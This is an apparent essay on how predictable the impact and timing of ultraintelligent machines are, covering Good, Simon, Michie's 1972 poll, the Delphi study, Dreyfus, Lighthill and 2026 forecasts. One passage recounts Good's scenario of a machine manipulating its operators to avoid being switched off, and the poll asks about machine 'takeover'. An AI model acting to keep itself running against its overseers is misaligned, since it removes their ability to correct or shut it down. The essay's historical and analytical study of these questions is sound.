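A passenger who can't predict each turn can still be confident that a friend will get him to the airport, because the friend is a competent driver. A driver who turned at random would be just as hard to predict at each junction, but would probably never reach the airport. Competence can make a result predictable even in chaotic surroundings. For example, anyone can forecast the temperature of a room with a good thermostat a month ahead, even though nobody can forecast the weather that far ahead, because the heating compensates for the weather.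 An ultraintelligent machine would be much better than a thermostat at correcting for surprises. If people knew its goal, they might predict its success more confidently than that of a human government with the same goal.

### When the goal is uncertain

These examples are weak because everybody knows the goal. A chess player is trying to checkmate the opponent, and a friend on the way to the airport is trying to get there. The fixed rules of chess also limit what the stronger player can do, and a game can end in only three ways.

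People might not know an ultraintelligent machine's goals, particularly if other machines had designed it. Elo ratings are also based on many earlier games, and there is no record of contests between people and ultraintelligent machines. The spectator's confidence therefore does not apply to a machine whose goals nobody knows.

Knowing the machine's goal would not always be enough either. A spectator at a chess match can predict who will win but not which pawns will survive. Similarly, people who tell a machine to eliminate malaria, and are sure that it will try, can predict with some confidence that the disease will disappear. But the machine might invent a vaccine, exterminate the mosquitoes, or move everyone away from the tropics. People therefore could not predict what would happen to them, which is what they most want to know.

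One answer is that machines with quite different goals may have some of the same effects. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, argued that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice, because humans need scarce resources to survive and machines might use them for something else. On this argument, one can predict the result without predicting the machine's plan. But the argument holds only for goals that require a great deal of energy and material, and someone who knows nothing about the machine's goals cannot say whether they do.

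The institute wrote that its job was not to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, and that "if the outcome were predetermined there would be no point in trying to intervene". That is sensible, but an outcome can be predictable without being predetermined. For example, a doctor treats an infection because she predicts that it will kill the patient if left untreated.

Good's warning about the power switch has the same form as the chess forecast. In the 1970 passage that lukeprog quotes, he imagined particular tricks a machine might use to stay on, such as choosing older operators who would not worry about losing their jobs and later replacing them with robots. An ultraintelligent machine would probably think of something better, but Good only needed to show that a way to stay on exists. A machine that wants to stay on and is cleverer than he was should find that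 way or another.

Muehlhauser (2012), who also compiled the lukeprog timeline, calls outcomes that can come about in several different ways "convergent". His examples are eyes, which evolved more than once, and markets. He argues that people tend to underestimate how likely such outcomes are, and he considers the intelligence explosion to be one. The arithmetic is simple. If an outcome can happen in any of five independent ways and each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one happens is

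1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

although each way on its own will probably fail. The calculation would mislead if the five ways depended on a common assumption. If all five require machines that can improve their own designs and no machine can do so, the chance is zero, however many ways there are. The same caution applies to anyone who lists many ways for an ultraintelligent machine to save the human race or destroy it.

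### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper gave a different argument against prediction in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), directed at those who thought they had discovered laws of historical development. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow, because if we knew today what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

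This argument resembles the one about the machine's plans, but it concerns discoveries instead. It applies more widely because it doesn't require a mind superior to ours. If Popper was right, people in 1800 could not have predicted the twentieth century, even though only humans shaped it. An ultraintelligent machine would make discoveries much faster, so the argument would apply over a few years instead of a century.

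Popper thought that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, could use scientific methods to predict its own future results. On his view, even an honest ultraintelligent machine could not tell people what it was going to discover, so people who could not predict its impact themselves could not rely on the machine to do it for them. It might be able to predict what human scientists would discover without it, since those results would not be its own, but that would be of little help once the machine was doing most of the science.

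As with chess, his argument also overlooks that people can often predict that somebody will discover something without knowing what it will be. In 1965 an astronomer could confidently predict that people would soon know the far side of the moon in much more detail, without being able to draw it. Doctors could predict that finding a cure for a disease would leave fewer people with it, without knowing what the cure would be.

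Popper accepted that the social sciences can predict that a certain development will take place under certain conditions, and he gave economics as an example. He denied that anyone could foretell history as a whole. His argument therefore counts against a timetable of the next thousand years, but not against a prediction such as "if machines can do a job for less than a person's wage, employers will stop hiring people for it".

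### Forecasts from economics and from physical limits

The economist Robin Hanson makes conditional predictions of this kind about intelligent machines. He thinks economists can make useful predictions about a world of machines because they can usually forecast without knowing what individuals are thinking. For example, they can predict that a bad harvest will raise the price of wheat. Such forecasts hold largely because of competition, since a baker who ignores the price of wheat will go out of business.

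Wages are a simple example. Suppose that a machine can do a clerk's work, that it costs $2 an hour to build and run, and that anyone can build more of them. Competing employers will then not pay a clerk much more than $2 an hour for that work, however intelligent the machines are. People who own the machines may become rich, but those who have only their labour to sell will not. This calculation supports the claim that an ultraintelligent machine could make people economically redundant, without requiring any insight into the machine's plans.

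Hanson has also tried to forecast how fast a machine economy might grow. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial period. Growth became roughly 280 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Another jump of similar size would reduce the doubling time to roughly three weeks to three months.

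Two earlier jumps are weak evidence for predicting a third, and the pattern does not guarantee that a third will happen at all. The estimates for prehistory are also rough. But unlike the statement that the future is an opaque wall, Hanson's method produces a forecast that people can criticise and that later events can contradict.

His method has a more serious limitation when the machine is ultraintelligent. Prices are informative because many buyers and sellers compete and because laws protect what they own. If one machine ruled the whole earth, as Cade feared, it would have no competitors, could ignore the law, and would not need to hire or pay anybody. Economics is therefore more useful for predicting the early period, when there are many machines with different owners, than for predicting the outcomes that worried Good and Vinge most.

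Lukasiewicz himself thought some long-range forecasts were sound. In *Premýšľanie o budúcnosti* (1974), a shortened Slovak translation of his book review for *Leonardo*, he discussed *The Limits to Growth*. For that 1972 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a computer model to predict a global collapse if growth continued. He remarked that the result was predictable without an elaborate simulation, since permanent exponential growth is incompatible with a finite environment.

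Lukasiewicz was much less impressed by the model's details. Small changes in its inputs altered the results, and T. J. Boyle had found a numerical error involving population and produced a solution in which the population remained stable. More importantly, the model left out how people would react. Lukasiewicz repeated a point made by M. Jahoda, a critic of the study, that Thomas Malthus's model, in which population always presses against the food supply, would give Britain more than 400 million people. The actual figure was about 56 million. He thought that people behave unpredictably under threat and can adapt a great deal, and that if humanity escaped the crises, it would be largely because of human psychology and ingenuity.

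Physical limits constrain even ultraintelligent machines. If someone built a one-gram computer and the number of such computers doubled every year, they would outweigh the earth within 93 years. No plan could sustain that growth on earth, so people can rule it out without knowing what the machines intend.

Human reactions make the machine's impact harder to predict. The impact would depend partly on whether people obeyed the machine, fought it or voted to turn it off, and reading a forecast might change which of these they did. This uncertainty would exist even if the machine's plans were public. It would shrink as the machine took control, because human reactions would then have less effect on the result.

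### What unpredictability does to the other two claims

If the claim is true in its strongest form, nobody can predict anything about what an ultraintelligent machine would do to humanity. Clarke then could not know that machines would succeed us, and Good could not know in 1998 that they would lead to extinction. But someone who argues that we can ignore the danger because it is speculative makes the same mistake as someone who is certain of disaster, because both treat an unknown outcome as known.

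Unpredictability weakens the survival claim a little less, because it doesn't affect Good's forecast of a world without the machine. But Good also needed to predict that the machine could deal with these dangers without bringing a worse one. If nobody can predict that, he could say at most that humanity will die out unless something changes, and that the machine would certainly change something. That might be reason enough for a patient with a fatal disease to take an unknown drug, but a patient with only a slight chance of falling ill would be unwise to take it.

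If someone who knows nothing about the machine's impact gives every outcome an equal chance, the probabilities depend on how they divide up the outcomes. If the choices are "the machine saves us" and "it does not", rescue has a chance of one in two. If they are rescue, loss of control, redundancy, extinction and succession, it has a chance of one in five, though nobody has learned anything new about machines. Those five outcomes can also overlap, so their chances need not add up to one. The strongest version of the unpredictability claim therefore gives no odds, and it supports neither Good's hopes in 1965 nor his fears in 1998.

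The strongest version of the claim is hard to believe because the argument for it fails at its last step. A more defensible version is that people cannot foresee most of the machine's plans and can foresee its impact only where many plans lead to the same result, where physical limits or competition restrict its choices, or where they know its goals. On that version, people can still argue that the machine would save the human race or that it would replace it, but someone who doesn't know its goals shouldn't be very confident in either claim. Good's call for safeguards requires only that a bad result be possible.

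Uncertainty about the machine's goals also differs from uncertainty about its plans, because people may be able to reduce it. No amount of study would let a weak chess player foresee a champion's moves. But the designers of the first ultraintelligent machine would have some influence over its goals and could test their methods on simpler machines. If they succeeded, the machine's impact would become more predictable, though its plans would be no easier to foresee.

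## How the early forecasts turned out

Good predicted when someone would build an ultraintelligent machine and what it would do to humanity. The dates he gave have passed without anyone building one, so his prediction about whether it would save the human race or replace it remains untested.

A missed date is weak evidence against the rest of a forecast. Someone who predicted in 1900 that aeroplanes would arrive by 1902 and transform warfare would have been right about warfare despite missing the date. But a missed date suggests that the forecaster misjudged how hard the machine was to build. This matters for the claim that the machine would save the human race, because it cannot save anyone from a danger that arrives before it is built.

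People can also check a conditional forecast once its condition comes true. In 1962, for example, Good linked programming in ordinary language to nearly perfect machine translation. Neither was possible for half a century. Then large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, made both practical within a few years of each other, so he seems to have been right that they go together. People cannot yet check his forecasts about society, which depend on an ultraintelligent machine being built.

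### Forecasts with dates

Four dated forecasts come from Good, Minsky and the economist Herbert Simon, another founder of artificial intelligence research.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Latest date | Years allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962 | "my guess of when all this will come to pass is 1978" | 1978 | 16 |
| Good, 1965 | "more probable than not" that someone will build an ultraintelligent machine within the century | 2000 | 35 |
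| Simon, 1965 | Machines will be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do | 1985 | 20 |
| Minsky, 1970 (disputed) | A machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1978 | 8 |

All four forecasts failed, though they concerned machines of different ability. Minsky's machine would have matched an average person, Simon's would have matched anyone at any job, and Good's would have far surpassed the cleverest people. Minsky's forecast comes from the *Life* article whose quotations he disputed.

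Good explained his 1962 estimate of the cost but not his date of 1978. He based the cost on the human cortex, which he thought had about ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each. He admitted that the estimate might be too high, because electronic parts would be much faster than neurons. The closest he came to justifying the date was saying that he expected work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially for about eight years, as computers and programming techniques improved. He added that his expectations might be wrong.

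Simon was equally confident in a 1957 talk. Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* quotes him as saying that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years later than Simon's prediction allowed.

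#### What one missed forecast shows

Good's 1965 forecast was much more cautious than Simon's. Good wrote only that success was "more probable than not", which means a chance above 50%. If he meant 55%, and that was the right figure for the evidence he had, the forecast still had a 45% chance of failing.

Now suppose instead that he had badly underestimated the difficulty, and the true chance was only 5%. The forecast then had a 95% chance of failing. The failure therefore favours the view that he misjudged the difficulty by a factor of

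0.95 / 0.45 ≈ 2.1

If misjudgement and bad luck seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that he misjudged it is now about 68%. That is some evidence against his judgement, but bad luck is still quite possible.

The more confident a forecaster is, the more credibility he loses by being wrong. Simon gave no odds, but he wrote as if he was nearly certain. If he was 95% sure, the same calculation gives 0.95/0.05, or 19, and the reader should be about 95% confident that he misjudged the difficulty.

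Good's guess of 1978 also failed, but it would be a mistake to treat the two failures as independent. He made both forecasts within three years of each other and presumably based them on much the same view of how hard the problem was, so an error in that view would make both fail.

### What other researchers expected

Famous forecasts are a poor sample of what researchers believed, because people remember and repeat the bold ones. Two surveys from the early 1970s give a broader picture.

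#### Michie's poll

*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), an article in *Nature*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field of machine intelligence. Donald Michie was a leading researcher in the field at the University of Edinburgh. The poll asked how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. It also asked when machine intelligence research would significantly benefit industry, when it would contribute to the study of the brain, and when brain studies would contribute to it.

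AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that answers on when human-level intelligence would arrive divided roughly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, gives the median of the 63 answers as 50 years, or 2022. Almost all later surveys had shorter medians, usually 30 to 40 years. She argues that researchers stopped being wildly optimistic quite soon after the field began. The best-known database of early forecasts contains only eleven other forecasts from before 1980, so Michie's 63 respondents greatly outnumber the people whose optimism made the field notorious.

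The poll is a good correction to the idea that everyone in the field expected thinking machines within a decade or two. Grace also notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic than survey answers. But the poll is not very precise, because it seems to have offered only five answers, and someone who expected the machine in 35 years may have chosen 50. AI Impacts adds that little is known about the method, including whether Michie ran the poll himself.

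When Grace was writing in 2015, almost three quarters of the answers still referred to future dates. The median answer, 2022, has since passed without a machine that most experts accept as equal to an adult human in general ability, so that forecast was also too early. It missed by much less than Simon's did, but nobody yet knows by how much.

The poll also asked about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Good and a few novelists were therefore not the only people worried that machines would replace humans. But the poll did not assign probabilities to these words, so two people who both put the risk at 5% might have chosen different ones. Nobody can yet judge whether the answers were right, because they concern what would happen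 after such machines were built.

Most respondents also thought that success would enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. They could believe this and still think a takeover was possible, just as Good in 1959 expected a good result but saw a substantial risk of a bad one.

#### The meeting at Lake Como

Michie also described a meeting at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972, which was close to the discussion Good had called for two years earlier. The participants considered what would happen as cities connected the computers that ran their telephones, electricity, traffic, police, banks and hospitals. They expected these systems to eventually plan and make decisions for themselves, and they worried that city dwellers might depend on systems that nobody could fully understand or control. Michie listed possible remedies, such as procedures for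 auditing programs, and programs that could explain other programs or teach people how to use them.

The group did not act on these concerns. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, a study of researchers' attitudes in the 1970s, argues that they put off action until machines were more capable. They said it was "too early" to speculate about the effects of their work on society. The study calls this disingenuous and attributes it partly to threats to their funding. That may be a fair account of their motives, but their uncertainty about the future could still have been real.

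#### The Delphi study

In *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (1973), Firschein, Fischler and colleagues believed machines were still far from human thought and asked experts about particular products instead. They asked when the experts expected a prototype and a commercial version of each, what people might use it for, and whether its effects would be desirable.

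Firschein and his colleagues surveyed 41 experts in artificial intelligence over three rounds. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and can then revise their own. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, had used the same method to survey experts for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

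The researchers described the results in IEEE Spectrum (1974), an engineering magazine. The experts expected prototypes of these products, among others:

- a system that could identify people automatically by face, voice or fingerprints, in the late 1970s
- a factory robot with coordinated vision and handling, by about 1980
- a universal game player, which people could teach a new game as they would teach a person, by 1980
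- a robot tutor almost as good as a human teacher, by the early 1980s
- a typewriter that could take dictation at normal speed with no more mistakes than a human typist, by the mid-1980s.

The forecast for factory robots was about right. In 1979, General Motors engineers published a vision-guided system for picking parts off a conveyor belt. The forecasts that required more general abilities were decades too early. In 2016, Microsoft researchers first reported a program that transcribed recorded conversation as well as professionals. The following year, DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone, though this falls short of being able to learn any game from a human teacher.

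The experts were less specific about social effects. They thought it very possible that the talking typewriter would displace secretaries or considerably change their work. That forecast was almost bound to come true, because it allowed for either outcome and gave no date or numbers. They also foresaw less direct contact between people, decisions made by fewer people, and complete dependence on machines for jobs such as weather prediction. Many of these concerns are still reasonable.

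The researchers admitted that the method had faults. Each participant needed about five hours to complete it, and some who disagreed with the questionnaire answered half-heartedly. When participants rated their own expertise, true experts tended to be modest and novices tended to exaggerate, so the study gave novices too much weight. The participants also saw one another's answers, so their 41 opinions were not independent. If they all moved towards a popular mistake, their agreement would make it look reliable.

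### The doubters

#### Dreyfus

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *Alchemy and AI*, a 1965 paper for RAND, that researchers were mistaking first steps for steady progress. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) summarises the pattern he saw, in which researchers had an early success and made grand claims, then ran into unexpected difficulties and were disappointed. A critic mentioned in IEEE Spectrum in 1974 compared them to a man who climbs a tree and believes he has solved part of the problem of getting to the moon.

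Dreyfus also gave specific reasons to expect trouble. People recognise objects largely through unconscious processes, and they use context to interpret ambiguous language. Michie gives an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence. A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If the sentence says "they" advocated revolution, the word means the women. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a machine needs some information about politics to identify who is meant.

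Armstrong and colleagues call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" and note that he was often right for the right reasons. He had no particular expertise in computing, and in 1965 most people would have thought it sensible to trust the AI researchers instead.

Dreyfus correctly identified what computers lacked, but he was wrong to think that digital machines could not acquire it. He suggested that the limit of what computers could do might be near. He wrote that nothing could then be done "directly towards building machines which can be intelligent", and that in the long run people would have to consider non-digital machines. By 2014, as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, digital computers could beat everyone at chess, produce understandable translations and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Language models now usually identify correctly what "they" refers to in sentences like Winograd's.

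#### Lighthill

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill to assess artificial intelligence research. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and comments by other scientists, including Michie. Some researchers had told Lighthill that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He advised readers to compare such predictions with how earlier ones had turned out.

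His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that solves a small problem by trying every possibility may fail on a larger one, because the number of possibilities multiplies with each step. Michie accepted this and called the explosion the "natural enemy" of researchers in the field, but he thought knowledge could overcome it. His example was DENDRAL, a program that works out the structure of molecules. For one compound with a known chemical formula, 11,428,365 structures were possible. Using a theory of chemical stability and measurements from a mass spectrometer, the program cut these to 22,366. Further data from nuclear magnetic resonance left only one.

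Michie's reply works for chemistry, where people already had a good theory to give the program. It does not show that a program could acquire such knowledge for itself, as an ultraintelligent machine would have to do. Michie thought that generalising from experience was the most interesting ability and the one researchers understood least.

Lighthill was right that progress would be slow for many years, and British funding for the field fell after his report. He was less accurate in predicting that practical automation and computer studies of the brain would separate, with little of value between them. Artificial neural networks began partly as models of the brain, and in the 2010s they became the leading method for recognising speech and images and for translating languages.

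#### Weizenbaum

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed by how seriously some of them took it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a computer could not understand people as they understand one another, because it had not grown up with a human body and a human life. He also thought that computers should not do some jobs, such as a judge's or a therapist's, even if they could.

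Weizenbaum's claim about what computers should do is a moral judgement, so no later machine can refute it. But one of his practical forecasts was wrong. He thought that a machine able to recognise speech was bound to be so expensive that only governments and perhaps a few very large corporations could afford it. Today anyone with a cheap mobile phone can dictate to it. The experts in the Delphi study erred in the other direction, expecting such machines about thirty years too soon.

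### Why experts are bad at predicting the date

Armstrong and colleagues used a database of 257 predictions about artificial intelligence, made from 1950 to 2012, to study the problem. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute compiled the database by searching the literature available online. Of these predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

Excluding dates after 2100, the experts' predictions had a standard deviation of 26 years and the non-experts' 27 years. Predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed. More than a third of all the predictions said the machine would arrive 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, regardless of when that was. Good's 1962 forecast of 16 years and Simon's 1965 forecast of 20 years both fall in this range. The data did not support a popular theory that people predict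 the machine will arrive just in time to save them from death.

A wide spread is not proof that any particular forecaster was wrong, but it limits how accurate the group can be. For any set of forecast dates,

average squared error = (standard deviation)² + (average forecast − true date)²

The last term cannot be negative, so with a standard deviation of 26 years, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) must be at least 26 years, whenever the machine arrives. Some of the spread is excusable, because a forecaster in 2010 had evidence that a forecaster in 1960 did not. The database also covers only people who chose to publish a date, and they may have been bolder than their colleagues.

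#### Missing feedback

Armstrong and colleagues base their explanation on research into experts in other fields. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat similar tasks, can break a problem into parts, and quickly find out whether they were right. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, but someone who predicts when a machine will match human intelligence is forecasting a unique event and may wait decades for the answer.

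Even the best credentials do little to make forecasts in this field accurate. In 1955 four leading scientists, including Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer of research at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Their forecast was badly wrong, but Armstrong and colleagues found the proposal careful and well organised, and concluded that at the time it would have seemed more reliable than Dreyfus's criticism ten years later.

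The error came partly from a mistaken idea of which tasks are hard. Computers already did complicated mathematics, which few people could do, so it seemed reasonable to expect them to master ordinary language, which almost everyone can use. By 1973 Michie understood the mistake. He observed that everyone is a grandmaster at finding their way around a room and picking things up, but doesn't notice because the skill is unconscious. He thought a trip to the tobacconist's would be much harder for a computer than guiding the Apollo spacecraft to the moon. The spacecraft followed simple equations, while on the way to the shop a door might be locked or the stairs blocked.

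#### Hard work and new ideas

Armstrong and colleagues also distinguish achievements that need only "grind", or sustained work, from those that need insight. A project manager can often estimate how long a bridge will take to build. But nobody can reliably say when a mathematician will prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem since the nineteenth century, because nobody knows what idea the proof needs.

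A puzzle in Michie's article shows the difference. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corner squares from a chessboard, leaving 62. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the rest? Trying every arrangement would take an enormous amount of work, and far more on a larger board. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no. A person who has this idea solves the puzzle at once, without a search that might otherwise take years.

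People can predict when an ultraintelligent machine will arrive by extrapolating the growth of computing if the machine requires only more computing power, but any date is largely a guess if it requires several new ideas. To support his dates, Good needed evidence that no major idea was missing, but his 1965 paper offered a speculative theory of memory and meaning that nobody had tested in a machine.

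Forecasts based on trends have done somewhat better. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published predictions for 2009, based mainly on the exponential growth of computing. Nine volunteers judged them for Armstrong and colleagues, and 42% of the volunteers' assessments were "true" or "weakly true", even though many of the predictions were quite specific. Kurzweil himself counted 102 out of 108 as correct. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that his model deserves more attention than his judgement.

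A trend can also be misleading. Armstrong and colleagues tested Robin Hanson's forecast of another jump in economic growth by asking whether the earlier jumps would have followed the same pattern if history had been slightly different. They thought the pattern would have changed, because climate might have delayed farming and a Europe without much coal might have industrialised later. The growth of computing power passed the test more easily, because it had continued through several changes of technology. This is a reason to trust forecasts of computing power, but it does not establish how much computing power an ultraintelligent machine needs.

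### Forecasts in 2026

Experts in 2026 still disagree widely. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies and surveys forecasters, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050, while superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, expected it in 2047. The experts' two medians imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

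Others expect it much sooner. In July 2026 the forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw a roughly 60% chance that AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark knows the technology well, but his company benefits when people believe AI is advancing quickly. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, by contrast, denies that large language models can lead to human-level intelligence.

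Forecasters now get some of the feedback that Good and Simon lacked, because they can predict how AI will perform on particular tests and find out within months. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The early enthusiasts made the opposite mistake and expected too much too soon. Someone who had learned only that AI forecasts are usually too optimistic, and corrected for that, would have underestimated recent progress too.

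The finding is a reason to consider dates earlier than 2050, but we can't infer from it how much earlier. Test scores could rise faster than forecast for years before machines surpassed leading professionals in every office job, because those jobs involve unexpected tasks and other people, while tests have fixed questions and clear scoring. Dreyfus's warning that early progress doesn't guarantee eventual success still applies, though machines have now progressed much further than he expected.

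The present disagreement is also partly about definitions. The institute's high threshold covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and the systems in the Metaculus and Clark forecasts could arrive without meeting it. Good's threshold is higher still, so anyone estimating a date for his machine has to start from one of these forecasts and add the time from human ability to ultraintelligence. That time depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion.
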